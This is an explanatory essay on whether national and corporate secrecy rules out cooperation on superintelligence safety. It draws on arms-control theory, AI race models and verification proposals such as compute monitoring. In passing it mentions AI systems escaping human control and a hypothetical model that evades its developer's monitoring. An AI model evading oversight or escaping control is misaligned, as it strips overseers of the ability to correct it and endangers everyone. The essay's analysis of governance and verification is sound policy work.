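# Does secrecy by countries and companies make cooperation on superintelligence safety impossible?

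## What is kept secret, and what would cooperation have to reveal?

Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Companies and governments, above all in the United States and China, are competing to build more capable AI, and some of the companies name superintelligence as their goal. Many researchers fear that such a system could escape human control or give its owner overwhelming military power. These dangers would extend beyond any one country or company, so even rivals have a reason to work together on safety. But they also have reasons to hide what they know about building advanced AI from one another, and often from the public. Many people conclude that this secrecy makes cooperation impossible.

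Whether secrecy makes cooperation impossible depends on what the rivals are hiding and what a given form of cooperation would require them to reveal. None of the main forms requires a developer to hand over its finished model, which is its most valuable asset.

### Terms

The concept of superintelligence is decades old. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", which Arbital, an online reference on AI alignment, treats as the same idea. A widely cited later definition, repeated in IEEE's *hyper intelligence*, requires a system to greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains of interest, so a program that only proves theorems would not qualify, even if it did so better than any mathematician.

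The US government has since made the word "superintelligence" more ambiguous. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new term has the same meaning as the old one. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, traced its definition to an existing statute, under which AI is any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. The US and China adopted the phrase for their own talks that same month, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" reported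 by Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, is about AI in general and may never address superintelligence in Good's sense.

A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable AI models. *California SB 53* (2025), as recorded in the AGORA database of AI legislation, defines the term more precisely as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Compute, the computing power that goes into training or running AI, can be measured in operations or in chips.

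Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies them has the model. In the 2024 essay Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner stressed that the weights are only a large file on a server. He distinguished them from algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models more capable. To steal the weights, a thief has to get the file out of the company, but an employee can simply remember an algorithmic secret. The essay estimated that such secrets, if American companies could keep them, would be worth ten to a hundred times more compute. By the summer of 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot had a model that the newsletter axrlab rated slightly behind the best American ones but competitive with them. It is hard to tell from outside whether the secrets leaked or others found them independently.

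Much of what a company hides is legally a trade secret. Under the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), information qualifies if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. A company loses this protection if it publishes a method, but can keep it when showing the method to an outsider under a duty of confidence, because the statute treats a breach of that duty as misappropriation. Military secrets lack this legal protection, so a government that lets a rival see how AI supports its weapons cannot sue if the rival uses that knowledge.

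### Three versions of the claim

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, state the strong version of the argument: "Proprietary technological models make effective verification impossible." Verification here means checking that a party keeps to an agreement without relying on its word. The reasoning is roughly that no country or company will hold back unless it can check that its rivals are holding back too, that checking means looking inside their laboratories and data centres, where the secrets are, and that nobody will permit this. On this view, there will be either no agreement or one that only honest parties keep.

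Each step is open to question. Some cooperation benefits the party that offers it even if the other side gives nothing back. For example, a company that gives a competitor a better test for a dangerous flaw gains if the competitor's accident would have hurt everyone. The information a checker needs depends on what the parties have agreed to limit. A government that would never admit foreign inspectors to a laboratory might accept a sealed meter on the laboratory's power supply.

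Much of Dodge and Hochberg's case has little to do with secrecy. They expect China to cheat and the United States to comply, because the rule of law backs treaties in the United States but, in their view, not in China. One of their main historical examples is Germany's violation of the Versailles Treaty, which they say the other parties knew about and did not punish. Openness would not have helped there, because the other parties lacked the will to respond.

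A weaker version of the claim is that secrecy rules out some kinds of cooperation but not others. The weakest version is only that secrecy makes cooperation slower to negotiate and riskier to take part in. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) lends support to both. Daley writes, "Every additional measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information", but still considers limited monitoring of AI training plausible, as long as Washington and Beijing each value early warning of what the other is doing.

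A single working example of cooperation between secretive rivals would disprove the claim that secrecy makes cooperation impossible. The weaker claim, that secrecy rules out some kinds of cooperation, has to be tested case by case. Hardly anyone disputes that secrecy hinders cooperation to some degree, though how much is less clear than the usual talk of trade-offs implies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists security and trade secrets among the values that people weigh against transparency, but adds that current practice leaves room to improve transparency, those other values, or both without sacrificing either.

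### Four practices that go by the name of secrecy

Most people think of secrecy as guarding assets against theft. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an adversary who stole a leading model's weights could erase years of technological advantage, strip out the safeguards and pass the model on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights up to December 2025. This is only limited reassurance, because the same report warns that data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, who are also the least likely to leave traces.

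States and companies both want this protection, but states want it more. *Situational Awareness* describes a tragedy of the commons in which a company that accepts security measures that slow its research by 10% falls behind its competitors, even if the country would be better off with every company accepting the delay. States also fear sabotage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists both sabotage and theft as reasons for the US government to keep strict control of any advanced AI project it led. The paper also notes that the government itself would suffer from less debate and less checking of its own facts.

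A state or company may also hide how far ahead or behind it is, even when there is nothing to steal. It may hide a lead to avoid spurring its rivals, or a lag to avoid losing investors, allies or bargaining power. This secrecy can be dangerous. Under one proposed deterrence scheme, each state would sabotage any rival that made a bid for AI dominance. The scheme works only if each state can see how far its rivals have progressed, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the United States and China are both prone to misjudge this.

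Hiding accidents and risks protects reputations more than technology. A company that admits its model evaded the company's own monitoring risks lawsuits, regulation and lost customers, and a government may not want to reveal that a program existed at all. Even within a company, the person in charge of a launch might prefer not to mention a failed safety test that the board may well want to hear about. SB 53 addresses this problem by forbidding retaliation against employees who report serious dangers. But according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, it protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents. It doesn't cover an engineer who discovers a problem while doing some other job.

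Finally, a party may hide a breach of an agreement. The most serious case is a covert project, in which one party hides prohibited AI development from the others. Governments are the obvious suspects because they can enlist companies and silence witnesses, but a company might also understate its compute to stay below a legal threshold.

Inspectors who are turned away cannot tell whether the host is hiding valuable model weights, evidence of an embarrassing accident or a forbidden cluster of chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the parties could presume a violation when one of them refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation. That presumption is harder to apply to AI, because an honest party has so much worth stealing that it may also refuse.

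### Five kinds of cooperation

Cooperation can mean anything from publishing a research result to letting foreign monitors account for every large data centre in the country. In rough order of what they demand, the main kinds are these:

| Kind of cooperation | What a participant must reveal | What it can leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety methods | How a safety technique or test works, with enough results for others to use it | Weights, training data, unrelated algorithmic secrets, its position in the race |
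| Warning of incidents | That something went wrong, when, and in outline how | Weights, training methods, most technical detail |
| Common standards | Its procedures for managing risk and the thresholds that trigger them | Weights, training methods, sensitive passages in the documents it publishes |
| Outside evaluation | The model's behaviour under test and, for deeper assessments, facts about its training and safeguards | Weights, which stay on the developer's machines; almost everything, as far as rivals and the public are concerned |
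| Verified limits on development | The location of its large data centres, the chips they hold, and a checkable account of their use | Weights, data and code, if confidential methods of checking work |

The order is only rough, because it matters who receives the information as well as what it contains. An outside evaluator may learn far more about a model than any reader of a published safety method, but the evaluator is one person bound by confidentiality, while the method's readers include every competitor.

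Sharing safety methods requires the least disclosure, because the giver chooses what to share. One party can also use safety tools without leaving less for others, and axrlab grants that everyone would be better off if countries pooled them along with open models. But the newsletter is still pessimistic, because even a country inclined to share finds it hard to do so with one that won't share back, especially when it fears that the other might pull decisively ahead. That fear applies more to powerful models than to safety tools, although the two overlap when a technique that makes a model more reliable also makes it more useful.

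Incident warnings can be useful without revealing much. Under SB 53, a developer's report need only include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved the developer's own internal use of the model. The developer has 15 days to file, and the report is exempt from the state's public-records law. The developer doesn't have to disclose how it trained the model. The weak point is the definition of an incident. The theft of a model's weights qualifies only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so developers don't have to report a theft that causes no such harm, even though other governments might most want to know about it. Reporting between states is less clearly defined. Berkowitz noted that when the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, it was unclear which incidents would merit its use or what each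 side would tell the other.

Common standards require companies to reveal more, but mostly about their procedures. SB 53 requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework that includes the thresholds at which they judge a model capable of catastrophic harm and how they secure unreleased weights. They may redact trade secrets or passages that bear on national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, report similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the American state bills share core priorities with international approaches. But publishing a procedure doesn't guarantee that a company follows it.

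Outside evaluation is one answer to that problem. The evaluator questions the model, tries to defeat its safeguards and reports what happened. In the most intrusive arrangement, an embedded evaluator works inside the company with access like an employee's. Even then, the evaluator uses the weights where they are and does not need to take a copy.

Someone who holds the strong claim can accept all of this and still object that methods, warnings, standards and tests will not stop anyone from building a superintelligence too soon. This is a serious objection, but making it means giving up the strong claim for the more modest one that secrecy rules out the cooperation that matters most. Whether the modest claim is true depends on what a limit on development would expose.

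Suppose that governments forbid any training run above a set number of operations. Baker and colleagues divide the job of checking compliance into two tasks. Monitors must confirm that the declared uses of large-scale compute, meaning thousands of AI chips running for months, are what the owner says they are, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. A participant therefore has to account for all its large facilities, including any it would rather keep secret. The models, data and code could stay confidential if trusted devices on or beside the chips did the checking and passed on little more than the result. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of those devices.

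A check can reveal sensitive information even if it never accesses a model's weights. According to Daley, monitoring training might reveal how fast a state can mobilise compute, where its bottlenecks lie, which facilities serve national security, and how a laboratory organises its most valuable process. Governments would sign the agreement, but laboratories, cloud providers and chip makers, which have their own secrets, would carry out much of it. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) quote the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on this trade-off between transparency and security as an obstacle to arms control generally. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists leaks of sensitive information among its own drawbacks, which its drafters consider worth accepting.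 Security and verification can also support each other. *AI Security Priorities* proposes hardware that would protect a model's weights from theft, and suggests that the same hardware could let a country prove to others where the model is running and who has access to it.

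## Why might secrecy defeat an agreement that both sides want?

The American and Chinese governments might fail to agree on a limit on superintelligence even if both preferred one to a race, both were rational, and neither planned to cheat. The strongest argument for this comes from political scientists who study why countries fight wars and build weapons that they would be better off without. Rivals have reasons to mislead each other about their strength, so they can't learn each other's true strength by talking. Inspections could reveal it, but they may also make the inspected country easier to beat.

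### Why rivals don't believe each other

War is puzzling because it destroys things that both sides value. Both would gain by agreeing beforehand to whatever settlement the war would produce. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates this with two parties who dispute $100. Either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. The fight is worth $30 to each party (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30. More generally, suppose state A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would cause losses equal to a share a of what is at stake for A and a share b for its rival. Both then prefer peace on any terms that give A a share between p − a and p + b. Such terms exist whenever fighting causes losses, provided that the two sides can divide what they are fighting over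 and don't enjoy gambling.

The range can vanish if the two sides disagree about who would win. If each is certain of victory, each values the fight at $80, and no split of the $100 can satisfy both. Rational parties could fix this by pooling what they know, so ignorance alone doesn't explain war. Fearon argues that each side also has an incentive to misrepresent what it knows. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide its strength so that a rival doesn't prepare for it. Everyone understands these incentives, so each side has little reason to believe what the other says. If a rival demanded less from states that claimed to be determined, every state would make that claim, and it would reveal nothing.

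Japan faced this problem before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had the better information, because its intelligence service had studied Russian forces in the region, while the Russians knew little about Japan's recently reformed army. Convincing the Russians of its chances might have won Japan the compromise it was seeking. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

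Governments' claims about AI have similar weaknesses. A government with a secret superintelligence project would deny having one, so a denial proves little. A government that was well ahead could prove it by demonstrating its best model, but rivals might learn from the demonstration what to copy or defend against. Actions that a bluffer would be unwilling to take are more convincing. In a military crisis, though, these tend to be moves such as mobilising troops, which Fearon notes can raise the risk of war.

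Even when both sides know all the facts, they may be unable to commit to a deal. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Both would gain from a truce, but without a sheriff to enforce it, neither can rely on the other. Repeated encounters don't help, because a gunslinger who trusts wrongly doesn't survive to try again. A related problem is that a state growing stronger can't commit to not demanding more later. If its rival expects to lose enough power, compared with the losses from a war, the rival does better to attack now. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's explanations to superintelligence and puts more weight on these commitment problems than on hidden information.

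### What else an inspector sees

In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts only about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them just somewhat more frequent than wars between states. They are this rare even though inspection seems to offer a solution. A state with nothing to hide can admit inspectors, and a rival who would see cheating immediately doesn't need to rely on promises.

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that an inspection open enough to reveal cheating may also reveal secrets that a rival can exploit. They call this the transparency-security trade-off. For example, a visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base. They reject the explanation that arms control is rare because states fear secret cheating. Enough inspectors with enough access could catch cheating, and paying them would cost far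 less than an arms race.

Their model has one state that may arm in secret and another that monitors it. Without a deal, the first state arms and the monitor may respond with weapons of its own or an attack. Under a deal, the monitor makes concessions and the first state doesn't arm. The deal has to be good enough to deter cheating. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ in each period. Success becomes public at once, because the newly armed state wants to use its leverage. The monitor detects a failed attempt with probability τ. In slightly simplified notation, the deal can deter cheating if

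δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλW − k

S is the value the deal creates, which the monitor can use to reward compliance. W is how much better off a cheating state would be with the new weapons than after getting caught, and δ, a number below 1, discounts the future. The left side is the reward a cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. The lowest τ that satisfies the condition is the transparency requirement. It rises when the forbidden weapon would be more powerful or when a state could build it faster and more reliably.

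The deal must also be safe for the state being monitored. The more the monitor sees, the better it would do in a war or an arms race. Beyond some level of openness, it would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the deal. This sets the security requirement, an upper limit on τ. If the transparency requirement is higher than this limit, the two sides can't reach a deal, even though both would prefer one to an arms race. So the trade-off is also a commitment problem, because the monitor can't credibly promise not to use what it sees.

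If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. The monitoring state would immediately see any attempt to arm, so it would be in no worse a military position than if there had never been a deal. Both sides would also save the cost of an arms race. In the main model, only one side can arm, but Coe and Vaynman extend it in an online appendix to two states that can both arm. The main results still hold in that version, which is closer to the American and Chinese situation.

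The severity of the trade-off depends partly on what the parties limit. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants. Building a weapon takes less time and space, and a state could do it at any of its many military bases, so inspectors would need to enter far more sensitive places. The trade-off is also worse when a state keeps other secrets at the same sites. Frontier AI shares some features with both cases. The data centres are large and hard to hide, like the plants, but the work inside them resembles ordinary commercial computing, and the same buildings may hold the model weights.

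### The evidence, and the case of Iraq

Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts that states will limit weapons they can monitor from outside, but not those that require dangerous inspections. The great powers roughly followed this pattern between the world wars. The Washington and London naval treaties limited large warships without any inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could easily spot them in shipyards. The same powers failed to limit air and land forces. Factories could switch from civilian aircraft to bombers, and countries with conscription could expand their armies quickly, so outsiders struggled to judge a rival's capabilities.

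Intrusive inspection could have settled the question, as it had in Germany after the First World War. Britain refused inspection largely to hide its military weakness. It had let its stocks of war material run dangerously low while promising to protect France from Germany, and the First Lord of the Admiralty didn't want outsiders to see the "bareness of the cupboard". American officials feared that inspectors would tell Japan too much about the defences of the Philippines. Officials in both countries worried about exposing facts that had nothing to do with cheating.

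Iraq, for example, refused full inspection even when it had no banned weapons to hide. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended, but American intelligence could not confirm the suspension from outside. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war, and the United States found out about some later concealment only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

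Inspectors therefore needed access to almost everything, including the presidential palaces, which were large enough to conceal weapons work. But Saddam lived in those palaces, and the United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with people planning a coup. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also handled Saddam's personal security, so an inspector who questioned its staff about weapons could learn how to reach him. In recordings that American forces later captured, Saddam and his officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost every visit that Iraq obstructed involved a palace or this office.

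Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Some intelligence analysts suggested that Iraq might also be protecting the regime, but this did not change the government's view, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspections had exposed nothing except weapons work, Iraq could have accepted them however intrusive they were, and there would have been no war. The claim that Iraq could have accepted inspections has better support than the claim that this would have prevented the war. Inspectors would have had to stay permanently because Iraq planned to restart its programmes, and it is hard to know whether an American government that wanted Saddam gone would have settled for that. Inspection was dangerous to Iraq largely because the United States was seeking to overthrow its government.

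Coe and Vaynman find a similar pattern in Cold War negotiations, where most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own. They calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure doesn't measure how much spending the trade-off caused, because the trade-off blocked only some of the agreements that states considered. The three settings also weren't a random sample. But the figure suggests that the problem was common in the rivalries that mattered most.

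Willingness to accept inspection also changes with politics. Vaynman argues that a state won't sign any agreement if it is sure its rival intends to cheat. If political upheaval inside the rival state makes it less sure, an agreement may become worth the risk, but only with intrusive monitoring in case its suspicion was right. On this account, the best chance for an intrusive agreement can come when a government doubts its own judgement of its rival, well before it trusts that rival.

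### An illustrative model

A simpler model shows how leakage and the temptation to cheat interact. Its numbers are invented and aren't estimates for real governments. Suppose a state gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if inspectors catch it. If they catch it with probability p, its average gain from cheating is (1 − p)G − pL. The state gains nothing on average by cheating when this is zero or less, which requires p to be at least G/(G + L).

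Suppose that an inspection of intensity t, between 0 and 1, catches cheating with probability t and exposes secrets worth 80t to the host. The agreement is worth V to each side before counting this exposure. A deal is possible only if V is at least the value of the secrets exposed by inspections intense enough to deter cheating. L is 70 in every row of the table, while V and the gain from cheating are both higher in the high-stakes rows.

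| Stakes | Exposure cost at intensity t | Intensity needed | Cost to the host | Value of the agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (G = 30) | 80t | 0.30 | 24 | 20 | No deal |
| Low (G = 30) | 40t | 0.30 | 12 | 20 | Deal |
| High (G = 180) | 80t | 0.72 | 57.6 | 50 | No deal |
| High (G = 180) | 40t | 0.72 | 28.8 | 50 | Deal |

At low stakes, the parties fail to agree because each host would lose 24 from the inspections, more than the 20 the agreement is worth. Halving the leakage would make the agreement worthwhile, even though cheating would be just as tempting. The confidential checking methods that Baker and colleagues describe are meant to reduce leakage in this way, though many are still unbuilt or untested.

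Contrary to a common argument, high stakes don't necessarily lead rivals to cooperate on superintelligence, because they raise both the value of an agreement and the temptation to break it. In the high-stakes rows, the agreement is worth 50 instead of 20, which would have been enough for a deal even with the original leakage if the temptation had stayed the same. But the gain from cheating is also larger, so inspectors need a 72% chance of catching it instead of 30%, and the extra inspection gives away more than the agreement is worth. Whether high stakes help depends on which effect is larger and how much each inspection gives away.

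Other changes could also make the deal work. If L rose from 70 to 180 in the high-stakes case, perhaps because other countries promised to punish a cheat, the necessary intensity would fall to 0.5 and the harm from exposure to 40, which is less than 50. Outside surveillance could also reduce the need for inspections. Suppose that satellites alone had a 20% chance of catching a cheat in the low-stakes case, independently of the inspectors. Inspections of intensity 0.125 would then raise the total chance of detection to 30%, and the harm from exposure would be only 10. The naval treaties worked in a more extreme version of this situation, in which spies and newspapers could detect cheating without inspectors.

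The model makes agreement look easier than it is by capping the loss from exposure at 80. Any agreement worth more than that would survive, however great the temptation. In reality, an AI laboratory's secrets would probably become more valuable as AI became more powerful, and a single visit might reveal the most important one.

### Is superintelligence a special case?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the dangers of superintelligence should make cooperation easier. It reaches this conclusion from the premises of people who want the United States to race, which are that the first country to build a superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about their own survival.

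A rival that expected permanent defeat might attack the project before it was finished. If the system could overpower any army, losing control of it would be catastrophic, and a race would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if a country won the race and kept control of the system, the few people in charge would have enormous power over their own country. Katzke and Futerman think this could end liberal democracy in the United States.

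Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two governments face a trust dilemma, while advocates of racing often assume a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will. Katzke and Futerman give each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their other two payoffs, 2 and 0, fit a trust dilemma if the 2 goes to a state that races alone and the 0 to the state it leaves behind.

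Suppose a government believes with probability q that its rival will hold back. Holding back is worth 10q on average, while racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is therefore better whenever q is above 1/9, or about 11%. Because a government would need so little confidence in its rival, Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

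Another example in the same paper implies a much stricter standard. In it, the United States is 90% confident that it could control a superintelligence. It thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, and it considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own. Building therefore carries a 10% risk of disaster and holding back carries a 20% risk, so the United States builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would do the same. If it were 99% confident in its own ability to keep control, it would need to be more than 99% confident that China would hold back. Weak verification is therefore enough only for a government that sees a high risk of losing control of its own superintelligence.

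Katzke and Futerman also argue that the transparency-security trade-off would be milder for superintelligence than for AI in general. They borrow a framework from Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, who argue that a technology is easiest to control when outsiders can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones and when it isn't integrated into a country's economy and armed forces. Most AI meets neither condition, but a superintelligence project might meet both, because it would need exceptionally large data centres that satellites could spot, and nobody would yet depend on a system that didn't exist. Governments could further limit what monitoring reveals by keeping those data centres separate from the ones that run military AI. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to build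 a superintelligence with much less compute.

Vaynman and Volpe are less hopeful about AI. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they place it in a "dead zone" for arms control, where checking compliance would probably mean disclosing algorithms, training data and plans for using them. They propose that leading states and companies instead agree on standards that make military AI easier to tell apart from civilian AI. They are mainly concerned with AI as a component of many weapons, while Katzke and Futerman consider a single enormous project. But Vaynman and Volpe's objection would also apply to superintelligence if companies reach it by steadily improving their commercial models. The forbidden training run may then look much like the permitted one before it, and the data centre would also contain the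 company's most valuable trade secrets.

A sceptic is most likely to reject the assumption that winning the race would be almost as dangerous as losing it. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2 in Katzke and Futerman's example, racing would be worth 1 + 11q, which is more than the 10q from not racing at every level of trust. The governments would then be like Fearon's gunslingers, who each prefer a truce to a duel but would most like to shoot first. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, and a government could accept their military premises but still want to win if it trusted its engineers and its constitution.

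Fearon, in another chapter of the volume that includes Vaynman and Volpe's, doubts the military premise that a superintelligence could reliably destroy or block even a well-protected nuclear arsenal. A country with such an arsenal could add decoys, hide its submarines or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities. If Fearon is right, falling behind in AI would be less frightening and secret cheating less tempting. But Katzke and Futerman's argument for cooperation would also be somewhat weaker, because it depends on superintelligence being powerful enough to make a race intolerable.

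If the situation is a trust dilemma, secrecy may not be the main obstacle. Fearon wrote in 1995 that two states in such a dilemma should be able to solve it just by communicating, since neither would gain by misleading the other into holding back. Katzke and Futerman likewise consider political will a bigger barrier than the technical means of verification. Weisiger's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (2024) argues that in arms control generally, adversaries have to be willing to negotiate before anyone can work out how to prove compliance without helping spies.

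## When does keeping secrets make everyone safer?

Openness lets inspectors check whether rivals are keeping an agreement. It might also help rivals who have none, because a government that could see the other side's progress would have less reason to panic about an imaginary lead. But the government might also see that the race is close and that it could win by being a little less cautious. And if developers publish their methods, a competitor can use them to build something dangerous sooner.

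### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to study how knowledge of a rival's progress affects caution. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and µ, then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winning AI works as intended with a probability equal to its team's safety level. Otherwise, it causes a disaster that hits everyone.

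A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much the outcome depends on skill relative to cutting corners.

Suppose two teams have e = 1 and µ = 2, and neither knows either team's capability. Each then has an even chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount d raises that chance by d/2, and since winning is worth at most 1, it gains at most d/2. But the cut also adds d to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, so it loses d/2 on average. Cutting safety therefore gains nothing, and both teams take every precaution.

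If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks and strong teams can be more careful. In equilibrium, where neither team could do better by changing its choice alone, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/2. A team with capability 1.5 chooses 0.75, which leaves a 25% risk of disaster if it wins.

When both capabilities are public, the leader's caution depends on the gap between them. Suppose the leader is at 1.5 and its rival is at 1.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the rival could overtake it by choosing a level just under 0.2. That would give the rival almost a 20% chance of success, which is better than the 0 it gets from losing. To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.3, the size of the gap, because the rival could then overtake it only by taking no precautions at all. The risk of disaster is then 70%. If the rival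 were at 0.4 instead, the gap would be 1.1 and the leader could take every precaution.

Public knowledge makes a close race more dangerous and a lopsided one safer. The paper's formulas give these averages over all possible pairs of teams:

| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Disaster risk if teams know no capabilities | If each knows only its own | If both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
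| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information generally raises the danger, except that when enmity is low and skill matters little, teams can be safer with all capabilities public than with each knowing only its own (bottom row). The top two rows also suggest that secrecy helps less than reducing enmity. With everything public, halving the enmity cuts the risk from 42% to 23%, whereas hiding the teams' capabilities from each other at full enmity cuts it only to 33%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could reduce enmity by building trust or sharing discoveries, and they warn that secrecy can hinder that trust.

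Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. In 2013 the three researchers thought the field was close to it, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. It is no longer possible, because companies now test their own models constantly.

### When luck matters

In that model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker side get lucky. A state with score k₁ beats a state with score k₂ with probability

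1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. With m = 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning, and with m = 20 it gives 88%. As m rises, luck matters less and the results approach those of the earlier model.

In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, secrecy is safer than openness only when m is above 6. At that value, a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning. Below it, openness is safer. When luck plays a large part, two states that know they are level gain little by cutting corners, so both become careful. Under secrecy, much of the danger comes from weak states that gamble because they suspect they are behind, and these states become careful more slowly as luck grows more important. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate low values of m with early research and new fields, and high values with the final stages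 of a race. They also find that states take fewer precautions when the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, because each state then gets less of the benefit of its own care.

The historical examples come mostly from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the United States would give up a race it seemed to have lost. The US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States increased its missile production instead. By 1961, when American officials learned the truth, their country had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Credible evidence of the real numbers might have prevented much of this build-up. But openness sped up the space race. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, the Americans saw that they were slightly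 behind and rushed to launch their own within four months. South Africa avoided provoking such a response by building six nuclear weapons in secret.

These cases fit the theory, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it. The missile race is also better evidence of overbuilding than of careless engineering. South Africa's secrecy looks less benign for arms control, because the country refused inspections of its reactors while it built the bombs.

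On this account, openness about capabilities is most dangerous when progress is rapid and predictable and the leaders are nearly level. AI in late 2026 may well meet those conditions, which is an argument for not revealing exactly how good unreleased models are. The argument is limited because released models already show roughly who is ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues also leave agreements out of their model, and they note that information can help states that can make their own restraint conditional on a rival's.

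It is also uncertain whether a country that knows it is far behind will relax. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more. Unsafe choices increased the risk to the player, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players chose unsafe development partly because of their appetite for risk, but also because they feared falling behind and reacted to their opponent's behaviour. The experiment varied only the maximum risk, so it can't show whether hiding progress would have helped.

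### Which secrets to keep

A developer can be open about some things and closed about others. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, considers openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately. Openness about safety techniques and goals looks beneficial. Publishing code and scientific ideas, and possibly revealing capabilities, could narrow the gap between competitors just as advanced AI arrives. A developer with a year's lead could spend a month on a safety method and still win the race, which a developer with a week's lead could not do.

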